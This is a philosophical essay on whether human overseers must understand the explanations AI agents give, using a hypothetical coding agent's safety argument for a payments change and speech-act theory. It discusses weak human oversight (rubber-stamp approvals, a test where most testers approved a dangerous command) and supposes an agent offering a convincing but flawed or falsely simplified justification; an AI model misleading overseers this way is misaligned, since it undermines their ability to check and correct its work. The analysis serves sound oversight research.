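# Must human overseers understand the explanations that AI systems give them?

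## What does it mean for an overseer to take up an explanation?

In human oversight of AI, people called overseers review what AI systems produce or do, and can approve, reject or correct it. Often the system supplies an explanation along with its output, which may be an account of what it did or an argument for accepting the output. Sometimes the overseer cannot follow the explanation. It then lacks what philosophers of language call "uptake", and they have argued since the 1960s about how much depends on uptake. An explanation that the overseer cannot follow might be a poor explanation, or it might not be an explanation at all. Either way, it might or might not still give her good grounds to approve the output.

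### The payments change

A company might use a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, to maintain its payments system. The agent proposes letting two servers, instead of one, retry a failed card charge. An engineer has to approve the change before it goes live. Both servers could end up charging the customer, so the agent attaches an argument that this cannot happen, because each charge carries a unique key and the database rejects any charge whose key it already holds. The agent adds that if two attempts arrive at the same instant, the setting that governs simultaneous requests lets only one through.

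Four things might happen next:

- (A) The argument is correct, and the engineer follows it.
- (B) The argument is correct, but she cannot follow it. She has never worked with that database setting, and the step that depends on it is opaque to her.
- (C) The argument is wrong. The database deletes its keys after a day, while retries can go on for three. She follows every step, misses the gap, and comes away convinced.
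- (D) She approves without reading the argument, which may be right or wrong.

Case D is common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to act, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one permission request per session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An approval does not show whether the tester skipped the text or read it and misjudged it, so some of these people may be closer to case C, but the decline over a session strongly suggests that people stopped reading. Anthropic now leaves most such approvals to an automatic check, which blocked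 89% of the same commands. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a change to a payments system is a very clear example.

### Four senses of uptake

"Uptake" can mean at least four things the engineer might do with the argument. She may recognise that the text beside the change is an explanation, offered as grounds for approving it, and not a log file or a licence notice. She may grasp what the text says. She may understand the matter it explains, which here means knowing why customers will not pay twice well enough to say what would happen if the keys expired early. Or she may accept the argument or use it, for instance by approving the change because of it.

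Writers differ over which of these they mean by "uptake". The term comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) says that securing uptake generally amounts to getting the listener to understand the meaning and force of the words. This includes both recognizing that an explanation is being offered and understanding what it says. McDonald (2020), in *Your word against mine*, reports that the usual definition today is the hearer's recognition of the speaker's communicative intention. The psychologist Herbert Clark instead uses the word to mean going along with what the speaker proposes. A student can understand an interviewer's question about modern poets perfectly and still decline to answer it. As Clark (1996) writes in *Joint projects*, "to understand something, you don't have to take it up". Blanco Salgueiro (2021), in *Uptake*, distinguishes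 uptake as understanding from uptake as accepting. It is best to use "uptake" on its own only in Austin's sense, and to refer to understanding the subject matter and accepting the argument in those words.

People easily mistake understanding an explanation for understanding its subject. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read correctly what each explanation stated. When they wanted something it did not contain, they often filled the gap with a plausible assumption and believed the explanation had shown it to them. For example, one type of explanation was a curve of how the model's output for one applicant would change as a single input varied. Participants more or less understood this explanation, but they misunderstood the model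 because they treated features of the curve as evidence of how important that input was.

An overseer's approval is weak evidence that they have taken up an explanation. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, describe four levels through which a speaker must bring a listener. Suppose Alan asks Beth whether she was there when they put up the new signs. Beth has to attend to his voice, identify his words, understand what he means by them, and consider answering. Success at a higher level is evidence of success at every level below, so when Beth says "no", she shows that she was listening, identified the words, and understood the question. Her answer is evidence of this because it has to fit the question. An overseer can click "approve" in response to any argument, even one that nobody has read, so the click doesn't support the same inference.

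Clark and Krych also ran an experiment that bears on how speakers normally make sure a listener understands. A "director" told a "builder" how to assemble Lego models that only the director could see. Pairs were much slower when a barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director. Builders who worked from a tape recording made many more errors, even though they could stop and rewind it freely. An agent that attaches a written argument and gets back a click is in much the same position as the director on the tape. Its position would be better if the engineer asked questions.

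Here is how the four cases come out.

| Case | Sees that an explanation is on offer | Grasps what it says | Understands the matter | Accepts or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, and she follows it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: correct, but she cannot follow it | Yes | In part at most | No | Open |
| C: wrong, and it convinces her | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| D: she approves without reading | Perhaps | No | Not from the argument | Approves the change, but not because of the argument |

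In case B, the engineer might refuse, approve because the agent has a good record, or hand the argument to someone else. Handing it on is a way of using the argument without following it. Cases A and C differ only in whether she understands the matter, and she cannot tell which case she is in from her sense of having followed the argument. In both, she reads the steps, sees how each leads to the next, and feels that the question is settled.

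### Explaining an output and justifying it

The engineer could ask the agent two different questions: why it wrote this change, and why the change is safe. An account of why the agent wrote the change has to identify what produced it, perhaps an earlier instruction to reduce failed payments or something in the agent's training. The standard for this account is faithfulness, meaning how accurately it describes those causes. An argument that the change is safe gives grounds for approving it, and can be sound even if nothing in the argument influenced how the agent arrived at the change.

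Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which somebody does it, and illustrates this with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, and an honest Chancellor may introduce it for that reason. A corrupt one may introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit explains why she introduced the tax but does not justify it. If she cited obesity instead, she would be justifying the tax but giving a false account of why she introduced it.

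Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies a related distinction to software that scores applicants for credit. The "context of discovery" concerns the system's internal logic, while the "context of justification" concerns reasons from outside the system, drawn from legal, procedural and social norms. Suppose the software reports that an applicant's age, 55, contributed 40% towards her rejection. That may accurately explain the score, but it hardly justifies the decision, and if anything it gives her grounds to argue that the lender discriminates by age. Górski concludes that such applicants need a legal justification as well as a technical explanation.

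The agent's argument about keys and databases is a justification in this sense. People naturally call it an explanation because it also explains why customers will not pay twice. But it does not explain where the change came from. An engineer who wants to know that, because she worries that the agent has some undesirable tendency, will not find out by checking the argument, however well she follows it.

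### Austin's three acts and two kinds of failure

Austin distinguished three acts that a speaker performs with words. The locutionary act is saying something with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying it, such as warning, promising or arguing. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as alarming or persuading someone. In one of Austin's examples, a speaker says that something is so, argues that it is so, and convinces his listener that it is so. Likewise, the coding agent writes sentences about keys. In writing them, it argues that the change is safe, and by writing them, it convinces the engineer or fails to.

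Austin offered a rough contrast between arguing and convincing. One can argue by using the words "I argue that", but nobody convinces anyone by announcing "I convince you that". What an utterance brings about depends on the audience and the occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) has the example of a warning that the ice is thin, which may persuade a listener to keep off or encourage one to take the risk. (Austin had people in mind, and whether a program can argue or warn in the full sense is a further question. The puzzle about uptake arises either way, since one could just as well treat the text as coming from the company that runs the agent.)

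Acts of this kind can fail in two ways. In a misfire, the act is void. If the purser conducts a shipboard wedding when only the captain has the power to do so, nobody gets married. If a bystander smashes the bottle and shouts out a name, the ship does not get that name. In an abuse, the act takes place but is flawed. Someone who promises without intending to follow through has still promised, but in bad faith. Austin warned that these distinctions are not sharp.

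The engineer's approval can also fail in both ways. If an intern with no authority over payments clicks the button, the approval misfires, and the company can treat it as never given. If the engineer clicks without reading, as in case D, her approval stands and the change goes live. But it is an abuse, because the procedure is meant for people who have formed a view of the change, and she hasn't. The abuse is dangerous because it looks the same from the outside as the approval in case A.

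The agent's explanation is harder to classify. Austin deliberately left misunderstanding off his list of failures. He remarked only that a promise must normally have a hearer who understands it as a promise, and that without one "it might be held" that the act was void. Later in the lectures he was firmer, saying that a speaker has not warned an audience unless it hears the words and takes them in a certain sense. Other philosophers dispute this.

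### Two questions about case B

Uptake may be a success condition of explaining or a graded norm. If it is a success condition, no explaining takes place without it, and the agent's attempt in case B misfires. If it is a graded norm, the agent did explain, but badly. The explanation then resembles an abuse in that the act is performed but flawed, though the flaw can vary in degree and need not involve insincerity.

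The other question is about justificatory force, meaning how much the argument supports believing that the change is safe and acting on that belief. An argument that the overseer cannot follow may lose this force altogether, at least for her. Or it may keep its force and only be a worse explanation than it could have been.

Whether explaining requires uptake does not settle whether an argument supports an approval. Suppose that explaining does require uptake. Then in Case B the agent tried and failed to explain to the engineer why the change is safe, but its argument is still correct. She could send it unchanged to a colleague who knows the database, and it would support his approval. Whether it also supports her own approval depends on what a person needs in order to have a justification.

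The inference also fails in the other direction. Suppose uptake is only a graded norm, so that the agent did explain, though poorly. It does not follow that the engineer may approve on the basis of that explanation. For all she can tell, the opaque step hides a mistake like the expiring keys in case C. That possibility may be a defeater, a consideration that removes support the argument would otherwise give. If it is, she has a genuine explanation but no good ground for approving.

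The question about force depends instead on a dispute about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case of Judith Thomson's in which flipping your light switch will badly burn your neighbour, through a coincidence nobody could foresee. You ought not to flip it relative to all the facts, but you may relative to the facts you know. In Case B, by contrast, the facts favour approving the change, but the engineer does not grasp the facts that make it safe. Some philosophers hold that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if it is within your perspective, meaning that you know it, could know it, or reasonably believe it. On that view, the correctness of an argument she cannot follow does not by itself bear on whether she ought to approve. It might still come within her perspective in another way, for instance if a checking tool she has good reason to trust had passed every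 step.

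## Can a speech act succeed if the listener does not understand it?

Austin never settled whether a speech act needs uptake (the listener's understanding) to succeed, or whether uptake is a norm that acts can meet to varying degrees. He writes that unless the speaker has a certain effect on the audience, the illocutionary act will not have been "happily, successfully performed". In *Uptake in action*, Maximilian de Gaynesford (2017) argues that the two adverbs imply different answers. An unhappy act is only an abuse, like an insincere promise, whereas an unsuccessful one is a misfire, meaning that the act was not performed. A warning that nobody understands might therefore be either a flawed warning or no warning at all.

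The contrast is a bit too neat, because Austin also uses "unhappy" for misfires such as a void marriage. But other passages are just as mixed. He says that the speaker must achieve the effect if the act "is to be carried out", which sounds like a success condition. He also says that a judge who hears the words should be able to decide which illocutionary acts the speaker performed, though not whether she persuaded anyone. But the judge cannot tell from the words alone whether the listener understood them, so if warning always required uptake, the judge would have to question the listener as well. De Gaynesford concludes that Austin had not made up his mind, which seems right.

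John Searle explained the effect more clearly in *Speech Acts* (1969). He holds that a speaker performs an illocutionary act by getting the hearer to recognise what she is trying to do. The effect "consists simply in the hearer understanding the utterance", rather than in a belief or a response. Someone who understands a warning but ignores it has still been warned. Likewise, an engineer who understands the agent's argument but rejects it has met Searle's condition.

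### Telling someone who does not hear

William Alston rejected the requirement that the listener understand. In *Illocutionary Acts and Sentence Meaning* (2000), he says he can tell you that the dean is coming to dinner, or ask you to bring him a towel, whether or not you hear him. If you don't hear, he has failed to communicate, but he has still told you or asked you. Alston keeps the weaker condition that a speaker who addresses an illocutionary act to someone must aim at that person's uptake.

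De Gaynesford thinks that Alston chose the wrong examples. A speaker can say that the dean is coming, or ask for a towel, without anyone hearing, but *telling you* and *asking you* involve you in particular. If you heard nothing, the speaker would naturally say "Well, I did try to tell you". This isn't decisive, since people also naturally say "I told you, but you had your headphones on".

Most people's intuitions seem closer to Alston's. *An empirical investigation of intuitions about uptake* reports two experiments in which people without philosophical training judged scenarios of this kind. They tended to agree that the speaker had performed the act even though the audience failed to understand. Agreement was highest for refusing, followed by warning, telling and promising, and it depended in complicated ways on how much was at stake. This is some evidence about how people use these verbs,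 and it counts against treating uptake as an obvious requirement, particularly for warning, which was Austin's own example.

Part of the dispute may be verbal. Reiland (2024), in *Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts*, argues that Alston is describing what Austin called locutionary acts, which are acts of saying something with a certain meaning. A speaker can perform these without the audience's cooperation. Austin reserved "illocutionary" for acts with a social or communicative point, whereas Alston applies it to nearly anything one can report with "she said that" or "she asked whether". Reiland also mentions P. F. Strawson's compromise, on which a speaker can issue something with the force of a warning even if the audience does not understand it, but successfully warns people only if they do. Alston could accept most of this and still disagree about whether an unheard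 speaker *told* you something.

### Can a speaker succeed without even trying to be understood?

In *Getting the Message and Grasping it* (*Philosophia*, 2019), M. Sluys goes further than Alston, arguing that a speaker can fully succeed in telling somebody something without producing uptake or intending to, and even while intending not to. The speaker only has to give her listeners enough to work out what she is saying in the circumstances, and it is up to them whether they use it. The case for this rests on examples, and I think some are stronger than others.

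A driver signals a turn, but the driver behind is looking at a phone and doesn't see it. The first driver has still signalled, even without uptake. But a driver can signal on an empty road, so signalling doesn't require an audience. The example therefore doesn't show that one can warn a particular person who notices nothing. No court will accept "I didn't see the signal" as an excuse, but this doesn't show that the second driver was warned, because he should have been watching the road even if the first only *tried* to warn him.

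Sluys also points out that people puzzle over texts and speeches for a long time and disagree about what the author told them. If you can't be told something without understanding it, it is hard to see how you could misunderstand what you were told. A defender of uptake can answer that readers misunderstand what the text says, and that whether they were told it is a separate question. But the example is still a problem for anyone who treats uptake as all or nothing, since most readers of a hard text understand some of it.

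In the most developed example, a flight attendant gives the safety briefing while a passenger, Fred, reads a magazine. Fred's boss, Maria, listens and understands all of it. Sluys thinks the attendant performed her act perfectly well towards Fred too. In another version, the attendant sees Fred take off his hearing aid, so she doesn't intend him to understand, but she still means to inform him because that is her job. In the last version, she hopes he won't understand. Her supervisor has reprimanded her over bad passenger surveys, and she wants Fred to answer the survey by saying nobody told him anything, which would show that the surveys are unreliable.

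However, Maria understands the briefing in every version of the example, so it shows only that someone can successfully address a group without every member understanding. If all the passengers were asleep, the attendant would still have given the briefing, but it would be odd to say that she had informed them of anything. In a bureaucratic sense of "inform", an airline has informed its passengers once the crew has read out the required text. The attendant did inform Fred in that sense, but this only means that she did her duty.

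Sluys's own condition also depends on the audience more than it first appears to, because listeners must be able to understand the speech act even if they do not. If someone ships a car to a place where nobody knows what turn signals mean, Sluys allows that the driver might signal a turn there, but not that she could signal it *to* the people around her.

### A refusal that nobody recognises

Much of the interest in uptake comes from Rae Langton's work on silencing, which began in the early 1990s. In her example, a woman says "no" to sex and means to refuse, but the man does not recognise her words as a refusal, which differs from recognising a refusal and ignoring it. Harris and McKinney explain in *Speech-Act Theory* that Langton adopts Austin's claim that a speaker must secure uptake, and infers that the woman has not managed to refuse. Langton calls this illocutionary disablement. She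 does not suggest that the woman has consented.

Langton compares the woman to an actor in an example from Donald Davidson. A real fire breaks out during a play, and the actor shouts "Fire! I mean it!", but the audience thinks this is part of the script. Sluys replies that the actor really is warning them once they can smell smoke and hear the alarm, because they then have very good grounds for believing him. That is plausible, but if the fire is still backstage and the audience has only his shouting to go on, it isn't clear that he meets even Sluys's condition.

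Sluys's reply about refusal itself is stronger. "No" has a public meaning, and a refusal is still a refusal when a man fails to recognise it, just as knowledge is still knowledge when people dismiss it. On this view, an obtuse or self-serving listener cannot decide whether the speaker refused. Alexander Bird has also denied that refusal needs uptake, and Mikkola (2011), in *Illocution, silencing and the act of refusal*, defends Langton's side against him. Refusing is also the act that ordinary people most readily agreed can succeed without uptake.

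*Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech* (Langton, 2026) restates the idea in terms taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Some rules forbid things, while others give people powers, such as the power to make a will. A will that does not meet the conditions is a "nullity", though making it breaks no law. Langton suggests that social rules similarly give people the power to refuse, protest or tell each other things, and that the same rules can leave some people's attempts null. She acknowledges that she does not yet have an account of these rules for ordinary communication. That is a large gap, because ordinary communication has no written rules, like those for wills, that settle whether one person has told another something.

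### Three objections to Langton

Miranda Fricker objects that this kind of silencing is less likely than a more familiar kind, in which listeners give a speaker too little credibility or never ask her anything. She thinks people would fail to recognise a speaker's speech acts only if they had already stopped treating her as fully human. De Gaynesford replies that listeners may misread a speech act while still treating the speaker as fully human. When a woman shouts that a wolf is coming and her neighbours assume she is joking, they credit her with playing a rather sophisticated game. This answers Fricker's point about human status but leaves open which kind of silencing is more common.

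Ishani Maitra objects that nobody has a criterion that reliably separates illocutionary from perlocutionary acts, so Langton cannot show that the refusal itself fails, rather than some further effect of it, such as getting the man to stop. De Gaynesford replies with an analogy from chemistry. If water requires hydrogen and no hydrogen is present, there is no water, and we can know this even if we cannot always tell hydrogen from oxygen. Similarly, if illocutionary acts require uptake and there is none, no such act took place. This reply works against Maitra, who does not deny that illocutionary acts require uptake, but not against Alston, who denies it.

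Nancy Bauer thinks that uptake is often irrelevant. In her example, a customer orders a cup of coffee and the waiter brings her a measuring cup full of beans. Bauer finds it unilluminating to say that the customer failed to secure uptake, and she thinks the problem in Langton's cases is the lack of any real human exchange. De Gaynesford answers that a failure of uptake can be the immediate cause of the harm even if something deeper makes it bad. That is fair, but it doesn't address the coffee example. The waiter recognised that the customer was ordering something, so he grasped the force of her words, but he understood only part of their meaning and got the order wrong. It would be strange to conclude that she never ordered.

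### Acts that need a listener and acts that don't

Although de Gaynesford defends Langton against these objections, he thinks that her premise about uptake is false as a general claim. Someone who says "I describe myself as a socialist" or "I blame capitalism for this mess" needs no audience, so the lack of one cannot be why the act fails. Other acts do need someone to understand them:

- Thanking and entreating need the person addressed. If you entreat someone to reconsider and only bystanders hear you, you have not entreated her.
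- Conceding an election and adjourning a meeting need only a witness. The members may be shouting too loudly to hear the chair, but the meeting is over if the secretary understands and records it.
- Betting may need both.

Langton's conclusion then holds only for acts that depend on uptake. De Gaynesford admits that this narrower conclusion may be too weak to support the free speech argument Langton wanted to make.

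This position is the most convincing of those discussed here, mainly because de Gaynesford considers one verb at a time. It also fits the engineer's approval of the payments change, which takes effect through a company procedure and doesn't require the agent to understand anything. Its weakness is that he sorts the verbs by intuition, and his intuition about "tell", at least, differs from the usual one.

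Some philosophers give the listener a larger role. On what McDonald (2021) calls the constitution theory, the listener's interpretation determines which act the speaker performed, so a request could become an order because the listener took it as one. *The Power of the Interlocutor* (2026) treats the act as joint work that the speaker starts and the listener's uptake completes. This view suits written explanations quite well, because an unread argument could be unfinished rather than void until someone reads and understands it.

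### Why "communicate" is different

Nearly everyone in this debate can agree that communicating something requires the listener to understand it. "I told her three times and she never took it in" is ordinary English, but "I communicated it to her three times and she never took it in" sounds like a mistake. As de Gaynesford puts it, "communication" is a success term that marks a joint achievement. The speaker has to make her meaning available and the listener has to recognise it.

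In the tradition that began with Paul Grice, a speaker can tell someone something without communicating it. As Harris and McKinney describe it, a speaker needs only to speak with the right intentions to perform a communicative act. She must intend to produce some response in the listener, such as a belief, and must also intend the listener to recognise that intention and respond partly because of recognising it. She communicates only if the listener recognises what response she intends, and she persuades only if the listener responds that way. On this view, Alston is right about what performing the act requires, and Searle's condition applies to communicating.

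De Gaynesford resists turning Langton's whole argument into one about communication, because freedom of speech does not entitle anyone to an audience that makes an effort to understand. The engineer's case is different because reviewing the change is her job. Her company can require her to make that effort, and can require the agent to give explanations she can understand. If it only requires the agent to attach an explanation, the agent can comply without being understood, as the flight attendant does when informing Fred.

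### What each view implies for case B

In case B, the agent gives the engineer a correct argument. She recognises that it is an argument, but she cannot follow the step about the database setting.

| View | What the act requires | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, read strictly, and Searle | She understands what the agent is doing and saying | The agent did not fully succeed, at least with the opaque step |
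| Austin, read leniently | Uptake only for an act without flaws | The agent made its argument to her, but the act was flawed |
| Alston | The speaker aims at her uptake | The act took place if the text was meant for her to understand |
| Sluys | The text gives her enough to go on | It depends on whether she could have worked the step out |
| Langton | Uptake, at least for acts such as refusing | She recognises the argument as an argument, so this is not the disablement that Langton describes |
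| De Gaynesford | It depends on the verb | The agent stated its argument, but did not tell her the part she could not grasp |

Alston's condition is awkward to apply to a program, because it depends on whether the agent, or the company behind it, meant the engineer to understand the text or only meant to fill in a required field. Sluys's condition is easier to check, because a company can find out what its engineers know. If the engineer could not learn what the setting does from the text or anything else available to her, she is like the people who have never seen a turn signal.

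Langton's argument has limited bearing on case B. The man in her example is wrong about which act the woman is performing, whereas the engineer recognizes the act but has difficulty with its content. A closer parallel to Langton's case would be an engineer who mistook the argument she was given for a log file.

The strict reading also works poorly for longer arguments. These philosophers mostly discuss single sentences, such as a warning about a fire, which a listener either understands or doesn't. The agent's argument has several steps, and she understands most of them. Treating the whole argument as void because she doesn't understand one step seems as wrong as saying that Bauer's customer never ordered. But none of these views includes a threshold for how much she has to understand.

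A bigger problem is that an argument can succeed as a speech act even if the listener cannot follow it. Suppose the engineer looks up the setting and now knows exactly what every sentence claims, including that the setting lets only one of two simultaneous requests through. She still can't see why it would do that, or how this fits with the rest of the argument. But she grasps both the force and the meaning of the text, so her uptake in Austin's sense is complete. By Searle's standard as well as Alston's, the agent has told her that the change is safe and has argued for it.

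Theories of uptake can settle whether the overseer recognized an argument as an argument, and perhaps whether the agent told her its content. They cannot settle whether she has to understand why the change is safe, because Austin and Searle never made that understanding part of uptake. If explaining requires it, the requirement must come from a feature of explaining that telling and arguing lack.

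## Is being understood what makes an act of explaining, or what makes it a good one?

Explaining is connected to understanding in a way that telling and arguing are not. A speaker who explains a fire wants you to understand how it happened, not only grasp her words. Philosophers who treat explaining as a speech act all build on this connection, but they disagree about whose understanding matters and whether anyone has to achieve it.

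### Three accounts of the act

*Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (Sovrano and Vitali, 2021) sets out Peter Achinstein's 1983 account, which depends on what the speaker intends. A speaker explains something if she utters words intending to make it understandable by letting the listener know that they correctly answer a question about it. In the payments example, the question is why no customer will pay twice. The listener doesn't have to end up understanding, but a speaker without that intention has only given an answer. Someone who replies "I am fine" to "How are you doing?" has answered without explaining. If she adds that she had feared a positive COVID test but it came back negative, she is trying to get the listener to understand how she is.

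Achinstein does give the listener one role. Speakers leave out what they expect a particular listener to fill in, and an abbreviated answer explains something *to her* only if she can recover the complete answer from it. For example, "The isolation level takes care of it" might explain something to a database specialist but not to the engineer.

Turri, in *Understanding and the Norm of Explanation*, proposes that an explanation should express the speaker's own understanding. The evidence is six patterns in how people talk:

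- Asking "Do you understand why this fire started?" works as a request for an explanation.
- "Sorry, I don't understand it myself" is a relevant reason for declining to explain, while "fires depress me" is not.
- If someone offers to explain the fire, it makes sense to ask whether she understands it.
- Telling her that she doesn't understand it is a more aggressive challenge than asking.
- If someone accuses her of being in no position to explain it, she can answer the charge by pointing out that she understands it.
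- Someone who says "I don't understand the fire, but I can explain it" sounds absurd.

Turri also derives the proposal from three premises: people should assert only what they know, explanations consist of assertions that answer questions such as "why?" and "how?", and understanding is knowing the answers.

All of this concerns the speaker. The matching sentence about the listener, "I explained it to him, but he didn't understand a word", doesn't sound absurd, which suggests that explaining is less closely tied to the listener's understanding than to the speaker's. But people also say "I tried to explain it to him" when the listener didn't understand, so usage doesn't settle the question, just as it didn't for telling.

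In *Helping Others to Understand*, Gaszczyk (2023) gives priority to the audience and restates the two older accounts as norms so that all three have the same form. Let *e* be the thing to explain and *p* what the speaker says about it.

- **Achinstein:** explain *e* by communicating *p* only if you intend *p* to produce understanding of *e*.
- **Turri:** explain *e* by communicating *p* only if you yourself understand *e* by means of *p*.
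- **Gaszczyk:** explain *e* by communicating *p* only if you put your audience in a position to understand *e* by means of *p*.

Gaszczyk's restatement changes Achinstein's account more than it may seem to, because under the new version a speaker who lacks the intention has still explained, though improperly, whereas in the original she hasn't explained anything.

### How a bad explanation can still be an explanation

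This difference comes from Timothy Williamson's 1996 idea that assertion has a norm: one must assert something only if one knows it. The norm is "constitutive", meaning that it makes assertion the act it is and sets it apart from guessing or ordering. People often break the norm, but a false assertion is still an assertion, which is why we can criticise the speaker for making it. Williamson compares this to games, where someone who breaks a rule "does not thereby cease to be playing that game". For example, a footballer who handles the ball commits a foul only because he is still playing football.

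If explaining has a norm of this kind, an explanation that nobody could follow breaks it and is a bad explanation, but it is still an explanation. In Austin's terms, it is an abuse and not a misfire. Turri leaves open whether the understanding norm is strict or only a strong tendency that allows exceptions.

Some philosophers deny that a constitutive norm can be broken. Searle used "constitutive" for rules that one cannot violate while still performing the act, and some conclude that Williamson's norms only regulate an activity that exists without them. Others think that someone who violates such a norm flagrantly enough is no longer performing the act. A chess player who moves a bishop like a rook has made an illegal move, but one who throws the bishop out of the window has stopped playing. Similarly, an agent that attached a page of random characters to its code wouldn't have given even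 a bad explanation of the change.

So the norm needs a separate test for whether somebody is explaining at all, and Gaszczyk isn't entirely consistent about what that test is. If you ask me to explain evolution and I tell you to watch a TED talk, Gaszczyk says I haven't given an explanation, because my answer doesn't itself put you in a position to understand. But failing to do that was supposed to make an explanation bad, not stop it from being an explanation. And Gaszczyk says that a teacher who responds to the same request by explaining creationism has given an explanation, though an incorrect one. The natural fix is to say that the teacher is trying to explain evolution and the person who recommends a talk isn't. But then whether someone is explaining depends on an intention much like the one in Achinstein's account, and Gaszczyk's norm is only a test of how good the explanation is.

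### Explaining something by saying what is false

Gaszczyk compares the norms using classroom cases. Jane, an expert on evolution, explains it over a semester to biology students, who come to understand it. She satisfies all three norms. Stella has the same expertise and says the same things, but she is a creationist who believes the theory is false. Her students learn as much as Jane's, as she intends, so she satisfies Achinstein's norm and Gaszczyk's. But she breaks Turri's because she doesn't herself understand evolution by means of the theory.

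One could defend Turri by saying that Stella explains only the theory, which she does understand. Gaszczyk replies that she never tells her students she is doing only this, and that they naturally take her to believe what she says. This reply shows that Stella is insincere, but it shows less clearly that she is explaining evolution itself. Her students still gain an understanding she lacks, which matters if one doubts that an AI system understands what it explains.

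Bill, a primary school teacher, tells his pupils that humans descended from apes, although he knows that this is false and that humans and great apes share a common ancestor. He thinks his pupils will follow the simpler version, and they do gain some understanding of evolution. Monica teaches her pupils the Bohr model of the atom, in which electrons move around the nucleus in circular orbits, because more accurate models would only confuse them. Gaszczyk thinks that both teachers explain properly, and that Bill would have explained improperly if he had given his pupils Jane's course.

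Achinstein and Turri treat understanding as factive, which means that nobody can understand something by means of falsehoods about it. Gaszczyk holds that a false theory can provide understanding if it is effective, for instance because it predicts correctly or has successful applications. By this standard, Newton's theory of gravity provides understanding and creationism doesn't. Similarly, Gaszczyk argues that a speaker may say that humans descended from apes, but not that they descended from frogs, because the first claim gives more understanding and better predictions.

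This is a plausible account of teaching, but it needs care when applied to oversight, because Bill's pupils don't have to approve anything based on what he tells them. Suppose the coding agent simplified its argument by saying that the database never deletes a key. Nearly all of the engineer's predictions about the system would still be correct, but she would be wrong about what happens when a retry comes after the key has been deleted, which is what she needs to know. A falsehood that helps someone learn can be disastrous for someone who has to make a decision, so "effective" has to mean effective for the decision at hand.

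### Students wearing headphones

Gaszczyk's norm has two parts that come in degrees. One is how well the speaker puts the audience in a position to understand. This takes skills that experts often lack, such as knowing what the audience already knows and noticing what it doesn't follow. Jane could know everything about evolution and still cover the wrong material or explain it at too advanced a level. The other is how much understanding the audience can get. Bill can put his pupils in a very good position to understand, but the understanding he offers is only partial.

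Being in a good position to understand also differs from understanding. In one of Gaszczyk's examples, all of Bill's students put on headphones without his noticing. He has put them in a good position to understand, but they understand nothing. The engineer in case D, who approves the change without reading the argument, is like these students. If the argument was clear and correct, the agent explained the change properly, even though she ignored the explanation.

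Case B is harder because the engineer is paying attention but doesn't know about a database setting, and learning about it is not as easy as taking off a pair of headphones. The agent has put her in a fairly good position to understand the step if ten minutes with the documentation would make it clear, but not if she would need a year of database work. Gaszczyk doesn't say how much effort an audience can be expected to make, which matters a great deal for overseers. Given enough time and training, almost any engineer could understand almost any correct argument about her company's software, so a lenient reading of "in a position to understand" would let almost any correct argument satisfy the norm.

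### Defining explaining by its effect

Another option is to treat explaining like convincing, which happens only if the listener is convinced. On this view, an explanation that the engineer can't follow is not an explanation for her. In *Perlocution vs Illocution*, Sovrano and Vitali (2023) find a version of this view in some theories of explanation and sort the others by Austin's remaining kinds of act. They also argue that different settings call for different kinds.

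| Kind of act | Theories | What makes something an explanation | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locutionary | Hempel, Salmon, van Fraassen | It states something about causes | Explainable AI |
| Illocutionary | Achinstein | The speaker answers a question, intending to produce understanding | Law |
| Perlocutionary | Holland and colleagues, Sellars | It repairs the listener's mental model or makes her beliefs more coherent | Education |

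These are minimum requirements, so a tool for explaining AI systems can also aim to help its users. For education, Sovrano and Vitali point out that one can't explain general relativity to a three-year-old as one would to a physics student. A legal explanation must give the necessary information in commonly understandable language, but it needn't suit each individual. In explainable AI, they say, people accept as an explanation anything that reveals some aspect of the system.

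The claim that different settings need different standards is sensible, but speech acts are a poor way to draw the distinctions. The example of the three-year-old shows that an explanation has to fit its audience. Gaszczyk's norm also requires this, without making the explanation depend on its effect. If a child daydreams through a clear lesson, the teacher has failed to teach her the material but may still have explained it. The legal standard, as Sovrano and Vitali describe it, seems closer to requiring that an ordinary reader be put in a position to understand than to requiring any particular intention. A company could meet it with a clear and complete notice that it hoped nobody would read.

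Their evidence comes from studies of two AI systems, one that predicts heart disease and one that decides credit applications. The researchers compared conventional explanations with two versions that gave more information, one of them interactive. The interactive version scored best on usability, but the two fuller versions scored the same on a measure of how much the information explains. This shows that people can find the same information easier or harder to use, but not which measure a court or a school should care about.

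The effect view also requires a definition of the effect. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, recall a dilemma that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim posed in 1948. If understanding is a feeling, it has no place in a definition of explanation, and if it is an objective achievement, it consists in knowing the explanation, so requiring it adds nothing. The first half applies to case C, where the engineer feels she understands why the change is safe, but it isn't safe. The second half is less persuasive, because a correct explanation can exist without a particular person knowing it, so requiring that person to know it does add something.

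### What people call an explanation

Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo describe an experiment by Waskan and colleagues (2014) in which people read about a scientist who builds a model of gamma-ray bursts from a distant galaxy. In one version, the scientist comes to understand the bursts through the model. In another, nobody has understood them yet, but a competent scientist who examined the model could. In a third, the model predicts well but is too complex for anyone to use it to understand the bursts. People agreed more strongly that the model "constitutes an explanation" when the scientist understood the bursts than in either of the other versions. Later experiments with more elaborate stories found a similar pattern among laypeople and scientists.

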